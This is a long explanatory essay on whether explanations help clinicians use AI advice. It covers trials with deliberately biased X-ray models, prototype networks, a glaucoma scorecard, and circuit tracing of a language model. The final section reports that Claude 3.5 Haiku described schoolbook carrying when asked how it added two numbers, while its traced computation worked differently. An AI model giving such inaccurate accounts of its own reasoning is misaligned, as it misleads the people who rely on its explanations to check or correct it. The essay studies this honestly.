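According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the "pneumonia" model was a network trained to predict age, and its map highlighted the bones, which lose density as people grow old. The standard model's map for a patient with pneumonia covered part of the lung instead. Michael Sjoding, one of the trial's senior researchers, described the body-fat maps in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the biased models' maps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease.

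The trial was a favourable test for heat maps. The researchers knew what the pneumonia model had learned, which they would not have known with a model trained on ordinary X-rays, and its heat map highlighted a plausible source of that information.

The only errors the three biases caused were false alarms. The biased model was still sometimes right, because some obese patients with respiratory failure do have heart failure. A clinician who saw the heat map highlight body fat had good reason to ignore the score, but still had to work out the diagnosis from the rest of the vignette.

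### Eleven points lost, about two recovered

Without AI advice, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how accuracy changed with each kind of advice, along with 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

| Advice | Change from baseline (percentage points) | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 | 75.9% |
| Standard, with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 | 77.4% |
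| Biased | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | 61.7% |
| Biased, with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | 63.9% |

As one would expect from models that raise false alarms, the biased advice mainly reduced specificity, the share of absent diseases that clinicians correctly ruled out.

With biased advice, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (the rounded figures in the table give 2.2). The interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have slightly worsened performance, had no effect, or helped somewhat. They did not fully offset the harm from biased advice, because even with heat maps the whole interval for biased advice lies below the baseline. But they may have recovered part of the 11.3 points lost. Recovering a third, or 3.8 points, is well inside the interval for the difference, and recovering half would also fit. Judging by the width of that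 interval, a trial this precise would need a true effect of about 7 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

According to the registry entry, the researchers had expected heat maps to help clinicians recover some of their lost performance. "No significant improvement" therefore means the trial did not confirm a partial recovery. It is weaker evidence that there was no recovery at all.

The trial also did not show that heat maps made clinicians rely more on bad advice. The estimates favour heat maps for both kinds of advice, by 1.5 points when the advice was standard and 2.3 when it was biased. The benefit with standard advice is uncertain too, since the intervals for +2.9 (without heat maps) and +4.4 (with them) largely overlap. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for replacing explanations with other safeguards, cites the fall of 9.1 points when biased advice came with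 explanations but leaves out the larger fall when it came without them, so a reader could easily conclude that the explanations caused the loss.

Even an effect this small could matter to a hospital. If the trial's estimates are right, advice without heat maps does more harm than good once biased cases exceed about 20% of the total, while with heat maps the threshold is about 33%. The trial is too imprecise to establish that the two thresholds differ, so a larger trial might be worth running.

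Another strength of the heat-map comparison is that it is between randomised groups. The comparisons with the baseline are harder to interpret because the two vignettes without AI always came first, and clinicians may have improved with practice or grown tired.

### Why clinicians did not recover

One possible reason is that the maps did not reveal the bias. A heat map shows only a location, so a clinician who sees highlighted bones has to infer bone density and then age. Getting from highlighted body fat to obesity takes fewer steps. An image filter changes the whole X-ray, so no highlighted area could be expected to identify it.

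But clinicians could have distrusted the score without identifying the bias, because pneumonia is a disease of the lungs and colour on the bones should have raised doubt. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the maps obvious and was surprised that they made so little difference. In one published example, the patient did not have pneumonia and the map highlighted areas outside the lungs, yet some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia. If the main problem were that the bias was hard to guess, clinicians should have recovered most from the obesity bias and least from the filter. However, only about 75 clinicians saw heat maps for each bias, so any difference between the three biases would be hard to measure.

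Clinicians may instead have misread the maps or ignored them. The participants treat patients on hospital wards, and the researchers acknowledged that other clinicians might understand such explanations better. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, they also suggested that clinicians might need training and that text might work better than images. Someone who has seen only a few heat maps could reasonably attribute a stray patch of colour to a fault in the map, and the benchmark by Saporta and colleagues shows that maps of accurate models often miss the disease. Researchers cannot tell from the diagnoses alone whether a clinician drew the wrong conclusion from the map or never looked at it. They could find out by tracking clinicians' eye movements or asking them what the colours meant.

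The participants may also not have known that a model can be biased in this way. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% were unaware that AI could be systematically biased with respect to patient demographics, and that only 31.6% had used clinical decision support before. A person who doesn't expect a shortcut has little reason to look for one, which suggests that ignorance was the cause but doesn't establish it. The clinicians who knew about bias would also have to benefit more from the maps, but they made up only a third of the sample and might differ from the others in age, training or interest in technology. Knowing about demographic bias is also different from knowing that a model can respond to an image filter. A better test would randomly assign some clinicians to a short lesson on shortcuts before they saw any maps.

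Of the three explanations, the one that clinicians misread or ignored the maps seems to me too broad to test with these data. The easiest to test next is that they were unaware of bias.

### Withholding the wrong advice

A clinician who rightly distrusts a score may still not reach the judgement they would have made without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied the same three diseases with 259 clinicians in nine states. They used no heat maps, and the errors were the model's ordinary mistakes instead of planted biases. One group saw all the model's predictions. The other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers only the predictions that the software withheld from the second group.

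| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the disease | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Had the disease but went untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The 12-point fall is close to the 11.3-point fall in the earlier trial, although the errors arose differently and the outcome was treatment instead of diagnosis. The harm from wrong advice therefore does not seem to depend on the unusual biases that the team planted.

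The follow-up also gives a rough idea of how much a heat map could achieve, since a perfect map would lead clinicians to disregard wrong advice much as if they had never seen it. Withholding the advice recovered 5 of the 12 lost points of overall accuracy. The remaining gap could be due to chance, but clinicians still left more sick patients untreated than they did without AI, and that increase was statistically significant. The comparison is imperfect because some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, an impression a heat map would not give.

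Jabbour and colleagues also compared clinicians by whether they had used decision support before. Those with this experience lost 9 points when they saw wrong predictions and regained all 9 when the software withheld them. Those without it lost 12 points and regained 3. This fits the idea that familiarity with AI helps, but the clinicians who had used decision support were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

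### Marked regions or comparison cases

The Michigan team's biased models came with heat maps that looked wrong, but in practice an explanation of wrong advice may look sensible. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University examined that situation in a 2024 study of 220 physicians, 132 in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine.

Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice and explanations that radiologists had prepared by hand. The physicians were told that the advice came from "ChestAId", a deep-learning tool that performed about as well as experts. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. Because no model produced the advice, the study tested only how physicians responded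 to the explanations.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses with marked regions | Correct diagnoses with comparison cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

Marked regions clearly helped physicians more than comparison cases did when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians did about equally badly with either kind of explanation. The small difference in favour of comparison cases could easily be chance, but each physician received only two wrong pieces of advice, so the study could have missed a real difference.

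Pooling the rows gives 75.7% correct with marked regions and 70.7% with comparison cases. This advantage came entirely from cases in which the advice was right. Marked regions seem to have made good advice easier to accept, but they did not help physicians tell right advice from wrong. A hospital might still be right to choose marked regions for their higher total.

Prinster and colleagues suspected that this ease has a drawback. They measured "simple trust", the speed with which physicians brought their diagnosis into line with the advice, and found that it was higher with marked regions than with comparison cases, whether the advice was right or wrong. They warn that marked regions could therefore increase overreliance. But the measure rises both when physicians agree more and when they decide faster, so some of the difference may just reflect quicker reading. A box on an X-ray takes less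 time to read than a second X-ray, and physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with marked regions and 23 on advice with comparison cases.

The tool's stated confidence was a random number between 65% and 94%, unrelated to whether the advice was correct, but it still affected the results. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with marked regions only if the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The boxes were also drawn more tightly at high confidence, so the number may not explain the whole difference. Physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, another case in which ratings did not reflect an effect on decisions.

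The study had no group that received advice without an explanation, and it did not record physicians' diagnoses before they saw the advice, so it cannot show how many of the wrong diagnoses were due to the advice. Some of the X-rays were hard to read. Even with correct advice, only 46% of physicians shown comparison cases and 64% of those shown marked regions identified a rib fracture. The Michigan trial did include a group that received advice alone, but it tested only one kind of explanation. In neither study did explanations reliably help clinicians reject wrong advice, whether the explanations looked suspicious or convincing.

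### What the vignettes leave out

The experiments used vignettes because it would be unethical to give clinicians biased advice about real patients. Vignettes also make diagnosis simpler than it is on a ward. For the follow-up, the Michigan team condensed each patient's history and examination, and revised the cases until practising doctors agreed that they contained enough information for a diagnosis. On a ward, clinicians have to gather that information themselves. They can also order another test, ask a radiologist or see whether the patient responds to treatment, and any of these might show them that a score is wrong.

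Other differences could make overreliance worse in practice. The median participant in the follow-up finished all nine cases in about 20 minutes, with no other patients waiting. In an editorial accompanying the 2023 trial, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues argued that the usual time pressures would probably compound such errors. But a clinician responsible for a real patient may check more carefully than one filling in a survey. Clinicians who use a model for months may also learn where it fails, or may stop checking it because it is usually right. In the trial, a biased model supplied the advice for half of the AI-assisted vignettes, a much higher share than a hospital would knowingly accept.

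Later studies have found some signs that explanations can help, but none establishes what happens when the advice is biased. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI advice alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. With the explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average includes both cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong, so it could have risen for the same reason as in the Johns Hopkins study.

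*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of genetic diagnosis from photographs of faces, reported results separately for right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, participants' confidence fell by 0.154 on the study's scale with explanations and by 0.056 without. When it was right, confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and by 0.296 without. Both differences are in the direction that appropriate reliance requires, but the standard errors were large, and lower confidence does not always lead to a different diagnosis. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* that, across the wider literature, the effect of heat maps on decisions is less clear than their effect on clinicians' opinions.

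A trial registered at the University of California, San Francisco, tests a different remedy for misleading advice. Clinicians give a first diagnosis for eight vignettes about chest pain or breathlessness before they see the AI's prediction. The researchers will then compare ordinary probabilities with versions that show the model's uncertainty or combine its output with the clinician's own estimate. With the first diagnoses on record, the researchers can identify who abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the advice, which was not possible in the Michigan trial.

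## Models with built-in explanations, tested on fetal age and glaucoma referral

Most of the explanations clinicians saw in these trials came from a separate procedure or from the researchers. Such explanations can fail because they are wrong about the model. A built-in explanation, read from the model's own steps, should avoid that problem. Two recent studies tested whether clinicians make better decisions with built-in explanations, one on estimating fetal age and the other on referring patients with glaucoma.

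### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that nobody should use a black box with post-hoc explanations for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model would predict as well, and that one often will. She disputes the assumption, held by many researchers, that models must lose accuracy as they become easier to understand, and points out that a well-known chart of this trade-off from the US defence research agency DARPA plotted no data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by interpreting the models, which helped them find and correct faults in the data.

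There is also a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, simple models exist. Many different models may fit a finite dataset about equally well. Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set, and the larger it is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can understand. Such a model is not guaranteed to exist, and finding one can take heavy computation and expert knowledge of the field.

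A readable model also makes it easier to allow for what it leaves out. A nurse using the sepsis points table can see that it has no row for recent surgery and take the surgery into account. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a criminal risk score that leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which many judges may not realise. COMPAS also has more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain an error.

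Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should be allowed to deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin concedes that the stronger rule would threaten companies that earn money from secret models, and that applying it too widely could drive those companies out of useful work.

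This position is hard to apply to medical images, because no one could make sense of a points table with a row for each pixel. Rudin instead proposes a network that compares parts of an image with stored examples.

### How a prototype network reaches a prediction

In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues introduced such a network, called ProtoPNet. They modelled it on the way an expert might justify identifying a bird, by saying that its head looks like that of a typical clay-coloured sparrow.

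1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid, 7 by 7 cells for the bird photographs. Each cell holds a list of at least 128 numbers describing that part of the image.
2. The next layer measures the distance between each cell's list and a set of stored lists, the prototypes. Each prototype is a copy of the list for one patch of a training image, so the software can display the patch.
3. The layer turns each distance into a similarity score and keeps the highest score for each prototype.
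4. The last layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each possible answer. The answer with the highest total is the prediction.

The formula in the third step is

similarity = log [ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

where d is the distance and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when d is zero. Here is a made-up example for a fetal scan with three prototypes and two possible ages, with ε set to 0.0001.

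| Prototype | Smallest d² | Similarity | Weight for 20–22 weeks | Weight for 28–30 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from a 21-week scan | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch from a 25-week scan | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patch from a 29-week scan | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 4.6 + 1.2 = 5.8 for 20–22 weeks and 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 for 28–30 weeks, so the network predicts 20–22 weeks. The explanation shows each prototype's patch beside the part of the new scan that matched it, along with the scores, so anyone can check the addition.

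Training pulls the patches of each image towards prototypes of the right answer and pushes them away from prototypes of other answers. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training image. Without this step, a prototype would be a list of numbers with no matching picture. Chen and colleagues tested six network designs on 200 bird species. Adding prototypes changed accuracy by between 3.5 percentage points lower and 2.9 points higher than the same design without them, which supports Rudin's view that the loss of accuracy is small.

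### When close patches do not look alike

Only the part of a prototype network after the convolutional layers is readable. Those layers are as opaque as in any other deep network, and they determine which patches end up close together. "This looks like that" is a good explanation only if patches with similar lists of numbers also look alike.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that image parts a prototype network scores as similar need not look similar to a person. They first added noise, too faint for a person to see, to photographs of birds. The network still named the species correctly, but it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, with a high similarity score. Their other experiment is more worrying for hospitals because the problem it exposed could arise without deliberate tampering, when images come from different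 sources. They heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. When they tested the network on uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell, although the two versions look almost the same to a person. The network had come to depend on traces of compression, but its explanation showed only matching bird parts.

The compression traces are a shortcut, like the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, and the built-in explanation concealed it. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that other noise, including the speckle in ultrasound images, could have similar effects. They add that the flaw is easy to spot in images of birds but could go unnoticed in medical images. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

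People's judgements of similarity can also differ from the network's scores. In *HIVE* (2021), participants rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the scores from ProtoTree, a related network that arranges its comparisons as a decision tree, and no significant relation to those from ProtoPNet. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, describes the gap as unresolved.

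It may be narrower for some models than for others, and *ProtoSSL* (2026) argues that researchers have to measure it for each one. The paper also asked seven final-year medical students whether matched heart tracings were convincing. The students saw only cases that the models had classified correctly, so their answers cannot show whether a bad match would warn a clinician of a wrong prediction.

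A prototype explanation can therefore show the model's arithmetic exactly and still mislead readers about the reasons for its prediction. The rows of the sepsis points table avoid this problem because a nurse understands "temperature above 38.3 °C" in the same way that the calculation uses it.

### Ten clinicians and 65 fetal scans

Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by taking fetal measurements, such as head circumference, and comparing them with a growth chart. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) instead asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to judge the age by eye from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads at 13 to 42 weeks. Clinicians aren't trained to do this, so they had good reason to want help. They went through the images in three stages, at least a day apart, first unaided, then with the model's estimate,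 and finally with both the estimate and its explanation.

The model was a version of ProtoPNet that chose among 13 age ranges, most of them about two weeks wide. Nicolson and colleagues removed its smaller weights so that clinicians would not have to read dozens of comparisons. After pruning, four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%. Clinicians were not shown the other 20%, so even this built-in explanation was incomplete.

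| | Average error (days) | Estimates within the model's range |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians unaided | 23.5 | 35% |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 | 70% |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 | 73% |
| Model alone | 9.4 | |

The model's estimate clearly helped, but the further improvement of 1.4 days with explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). That test treated the two stages as if different people had done them, which discards information. Comparing each clinician with their own earlier result gives a 95% interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. An improvement of 4.5 days would be more than half of what the estimate achieved, so a useful benefit is possible but not established. Clinicians always saw the explanations last, as in the insulin study, so practice could account for some or all of the gain.

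The effect of the explanations varied widely between clinicians. Error fell for six of them, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. Some of this spread must be chance, but the study did not repeat the second stage, so it cannot show how much. Some of the largest changes in error accompanied changes in how far the clinician followed the model. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and that clinician's error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and the error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

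The model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so clinicians who copied it more often would tend to do better whether or not they understood the explanation. Copying cannot explain all of the improvement, because a third clinician improved by 7.1 days while agreement with the model rose only from 29% to 37%.

The clinicians' comments suggest that the gap in perceived similarity was a practical problem. One said the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". None of the clinicians had used heat maps to analyse images before. Another clinician wanted no explanation if the algorithm had been proved accurate, a position some researchers also defend.

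Clinicians who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve more (correlation 0.74), but with only ten people, the strength of this link is very uncertain. In the sepsis dosing study, by contrast, intensive-care doctors' ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice. Average confidence rose slightly with explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5, but trust in the model did not. Nothing the researchers asked about beforehand, such as age, experience or opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit, though ten clinicians are too few to rule out such a pattern.

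An earlier pilot had more promising results. In *Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested one clinician on 64 images. The clinician's error fell from 23.3 days to 9.2 with the model's estimates, and by another 0.8 days with explanations. The clinician's initial error was almost the same as the later group's average, but the estimates helped this clinician far more. In the later study, some clinicians followed the model nearly all the time and others seldom did, which a pilot with one person could not have revealed. With a different clinician, the explanations could equally have slightly increased the error.

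### Appropriate reliance when the answer is a number

The usual definition of appropriate reliance assumes that advice is either right or wrong. An estimate of fetal age is nearly always wrong by at least a day or two, so Nicolson and colleagues compare it with the clinician's own first estimate instead. Write y for the true age, a for the clinician's unaided estimate, b for the final one and m for the model's. Then

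- the clinician *should* rely on the model if |m − y| < |a − y|
- the clinician *did* rely on it if |b − m| < |a − m|

Reliance is appropriate if both statements are true or both are false. It is underreliance if only the first is true and overreliance if only the second is true. Suppose the true age is 200 days.

| Unaided estimate | Model's estimate | Final estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
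| 180 | 195 | 190 | Appropriate reliance |
| 180 | 195 | 180 | Underreliance |
| 198 | 185 | 190 | Overreliance |
| 198 | 185 | 198 | Appropriate reliance |
| 190 | 212 | 200 | Overreliance |

In the bottom row, the clinician reaches exactly the right answer and still counts as overreliant. The model's error was 12 days and the clinician's initial error was only 10, so by this definition the clinician should have ignored the model. But the errors were in opposite directions, so choosing a value between the two estimates was sensible. Nicolson and colleagues say they judge whether the behaviour was justified, not whether the estimate improved. The measure also doesn't account for how far the clinician moves, so a clinician who shifts by one day counts the same as one who adopts the model's answer.

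Clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With explanations, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance, so the clinicians erred mainly by ignoring a model that performed better than they did.

A high score on this measure, like high overall accuracy, does not prove that someone can tell good advice from bad. If the model is closer to the truth than the clinician for 75 of 100 scans, a clinician who always moves their estimate towards the model's scores 75%.

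### Eighty-seven optometrists and a scorecard

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and sometimes causes no symptoms until late. Optometrists have to decide whether and how soon to refer a patient to a specialist. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared built-in and post-hoc explanations on this decision. Each of 87 optometrists read 20 vignettes and chose referral within 3 months, referral in 3 to 12 months, or no referral. The correct answer depended on whether and when the patient later had surgery.

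The optometrists judged five cases without AI and five in each of three other conditions:

- a recommendation alone, from a deep network
- the same network's recommendation with the names of the three inputs that had the highest SHAP scores
- a recommendation from a scorecard, with the full calculation

The scorecard is a points table of the kind that Rudin favours. In one example the patient starts with 470 points and loses 9, 55, 19, 28 and 17 for five measurements, leaving 342. A total below 395 means a referral within 3 months. The researchers chose cases in which the scorecard and the network made the same recommendation, which was right in four of the five cases in each condition. Any difference between the AI conditions should therefore come from what the optometrists saw beside the recommendation.

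On a larger set of patients, however, the network was right for 77% and the scorecard for 71%, so making the model readable seems to have reduced its accuracy here. But the network's advantage came from patients who did not need surgery. Of those who had surgery within 3 months, the scorecard identified 69% and the network 35%. A clinic that worries most about missing urgent cases might well prefer the scorecard.

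The table shows how the optometrists did. The middle row follows from the reported averages.

| | No AI | Recommendation alone | With SHAP list | With scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 51% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Followed a right recommendation | | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| Followed a wrong recommendation | | 77% | 92% | 85% |

Optometrists did significantly better with AI than without it, but they always saw the cases without AI first, so practice may have contributed. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three AI conditions. Most of the improvement was already present when optometrists saw only the AI's recommendation, without an explanation.

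When the recommendation was wrong, 67 of the 87 optometrists followed it when given no explanation, 80 when given the SHAP list and 74 when given the scorecard. Only the difference between the SHAP list and no explanation was significant. Because the scorecard's result could not be distinguished from either of the others, the study does not show that built-in explanations avoid the overreliance seen with post-hoc ones.

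Optometrists followed wrong recommendations more often than right ones in every condition. The wrong recommendations were for cases that both models got wrong, so the measurements probably suggested the wrong answer and may have misled the optometrists too. Nobody recorded the optometrists' judgements before they saw the recommendations, which would have settled this. Each optometrist saw only one wrong recommendation per condition, from a pool of four cases, and Gomez and colleagues advise caution about this result.

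They also report anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first suggestion one sees. They scored each decision 0 if it matched the recommendation, 1 if it was one category away (say, a referral in 3 to 12 months instead of within 3) and 2 if it was two away. The average was 0.33 with the recommendation alone, 0.24 with the SHAP list and 0.22 with the scorecard, so both explanations kept optometrists closer to the AI's recommendations. Whether this was a bias is debatable, because an optometrist who followed every recommendation would have scored 0 and been right 80% of the time, compared with 51% for optometrists working alone. However, the explanations were supposed to help optometrists tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and they seem to have drawn optometrists towards both.

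The AI's 80% should also be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers fixed it when they chose the cases. The AI had learned to predict surgery, while the optometrists were deciding whom to refer. An early, precautionary referral counted as wrong if no surgery followed. The study may therefore overstate how much better the AI is at deciding whom to refer.

Most optometrists (54%) preferred the scorecard, while 31% preferred the SHAP list and 2% the recommendation alone. They also said they took the AI's advice into account more with the scorecard than with the SHAP list, but they followed it almost equally often (79% and 78%).

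Referrals were better with AI than without it, whether or not the AI gave explanations. The claim in the preprint's title that "Explainable AI" improves referrals is therefore true only in comparison with no AI. The journal version, *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI for glaucoma* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025), concludes that explanations did not improve performance and made it less clear when to trust the AI. Both versions report the same main accuracy figures, which fit the later conclusion better.

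### Whether greater faithfulness was enough

The scorecard is about as faithful as an explanation can be, because its points are the ones used to calculate the result. The SHAP list shows three inputs but not how much each contributed. Replacing the list with the scorecard raised accuracy by two percentage points, which could be due to chance. In the fetal-age study, adding an explanation taken from the model's own steps reduced the error by an amount that could also be due to chance. So a more faithful explanation did not clearly improve decisions in either task.

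These results do not show that faithfulness is useless, because neither study varied it alone. The scorecard also gave more information than the SHAP list, in a format that many clinicians already know, while the prototype display was unfamiliar and left the reader to guess why two patches matched. Researchers could isolate faithfulness by giving two groups the same scorecard layout, with the true points for one group and false but medically plausible points for the other. They would need many more than one wrong recommendation per person. If both groups decided equally well, any benefit from the scorecard would not be due to its faithfulness.

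*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype networks in medical imaging, found only one study, by Nicolson and colleagues, that compared clinicians' decisions with and without the networks' explanations. The survey recommends testing separately whether a prototype drives the prediction, whether it has clinical meaning and whether it helps clinicians.

Rudin's argument also applies to people who are not treating a patient. An engineer reading a scorecard may notice that a dangerous eye pressure adds points when it should subtract them, and can correct the table before optometrists use it. Neither study tested this use, which could justify a readable model even if clinicians' decisions stayed the same.

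## A language model's stated reasons and its traced computation

A language model can answer a question and then explain in words how it reached the answer. The same network produces both, but it usually generates the explanation like any other text, so the explanation isn't built into the computation the way the points on a scorecard are. To check whether the explanation is faithful, researchers need an independent view of the computation, which they rarely have for large models. Researchers at Anthropic had one in a study of simple addition.

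### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method children learn at school. The table compares that description with the computation the researchers traced inside the network.

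| Part of the sum | Claude's description | Traced computation |
|---|---|---|
| Last digits | 6 + 9 = 15 | Numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5 |
| Carrying | Carry the 1 | No carrying step found |
| Size | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92 |
| Answer | 95 | Near 92 and ending in 5, so 95 |

The network computes the last digit and the rough size in parallel, then combines them. The estimate of 92 is slightly off, but the answer is still correct because 95 is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. Claude's description is therefore partly right about the last digits and wrong about the rest. The researchers found the same paths when they traced the sum on its own and in the conversation where they asked for an explanation.

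Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed separately as training adjusted the weights. The explanation may therefore not match the method. An engineer who relied on it to fix the model's arithmetic might spend a long time looking for a faulty carrying step that the model doesn't use.

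### From a network to a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. Claude splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Attention layers move information between tokens, and the layers in between process the information at each token. A single unit in these processing layers often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of the units would be hard to read. The researchers took four steps to make a readable diagram.

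1. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the processing layers from more readable parts, which they call features. (These are internal to the network, unlike the inputs that LIME and SHAP score.) The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
2. They worked out what each relevant feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.
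3. They drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer.
4. They changed the activity of some features in the original network and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

The training in the first step minimises

Σ ‖yˡ − ŷˡ‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where yˡ is the output of processing layer l in the original network, ŷˡ is the second network's version of it, and the sum runs over the layers. The squared differences reward accuracy. The penalty keeps most features switched off at any moment, which makes the remaining ones easier to interpret, and λ sets the balance between the two.

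In the graph, an arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is how active s is on this prompt and w(s→t) is the weight connecting the two. Suppose "ends in 6" contributes 0.8 to the feature for "6 plus 9", "ends in 9" contributes 0.7, and the feature needs a total of 1 to switch on. Neither digit is enough alone, so the feature behaves like the AND alert in the sepsis example. SHAP would report one score for each digit. The graph also shows where they combine.

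Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Software removes the parts with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then group related features by hand.

### Changing the original network

The graph describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of one group of features at a time in Claude itself.

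| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | Claude answers 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9 |
| "Ends in 9" | Claude answers 91, where the same logic predicts 92 |
| Rough size of the two numbers | The size path weakens and the last-digit path does not |

The separate effects on the two paths support the claim that they run in parallel. The answer 91 is a reason not to read too much into individual answers, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, even though the answer 98 also looks like striking confirmation.

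Lindsey and colleagues also tested the feature for "6 plus 9" on a task that does not look like addition, in which Claude completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year, 1995, is 1959 plus 36, and the feature was active here as well. When they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that they had labelled the feature correctly, because the change matched the label in a quite different setting.

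### What the tracing misses

Rudin's objection to explaining a network through an imitation applies here. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the processing layers of a small 18-layer test model with readable features, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. They counted only tokens that the test model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy ones. Claude's replacement reproduced the outputs of the processing layers less accurately, with an error of 21.7% against 11.5% for the test model.

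When the researchers study a prompt, they add correction terms that make up the difference. The outputs then match exactly, but only because the corrections guarantee it, just as SHAP scores always add up to the model's output. The corrections appear in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret. When a request to write malware used scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were corrections, and the researchers could not trace why Claude refused.

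The method also takes the attention layers as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In one example, Claude had to choose which of three years the Second World War ended in. The graph showed that it answered B because the network had internally marked B as the correct option, but not how the network had recognised 1945 as correct. Researchers often test medical language models on multiple-choice exam questions, and tracing would probably not show how the models recognised the correct option there either.

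Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even their graphs capture only a small fraction of what the network does. Addition is among the easiest cases because researchers can test a feature on every possible sum, but the team still mistook the "6 plus 9" feature at first for one that represents sums ending in 5.

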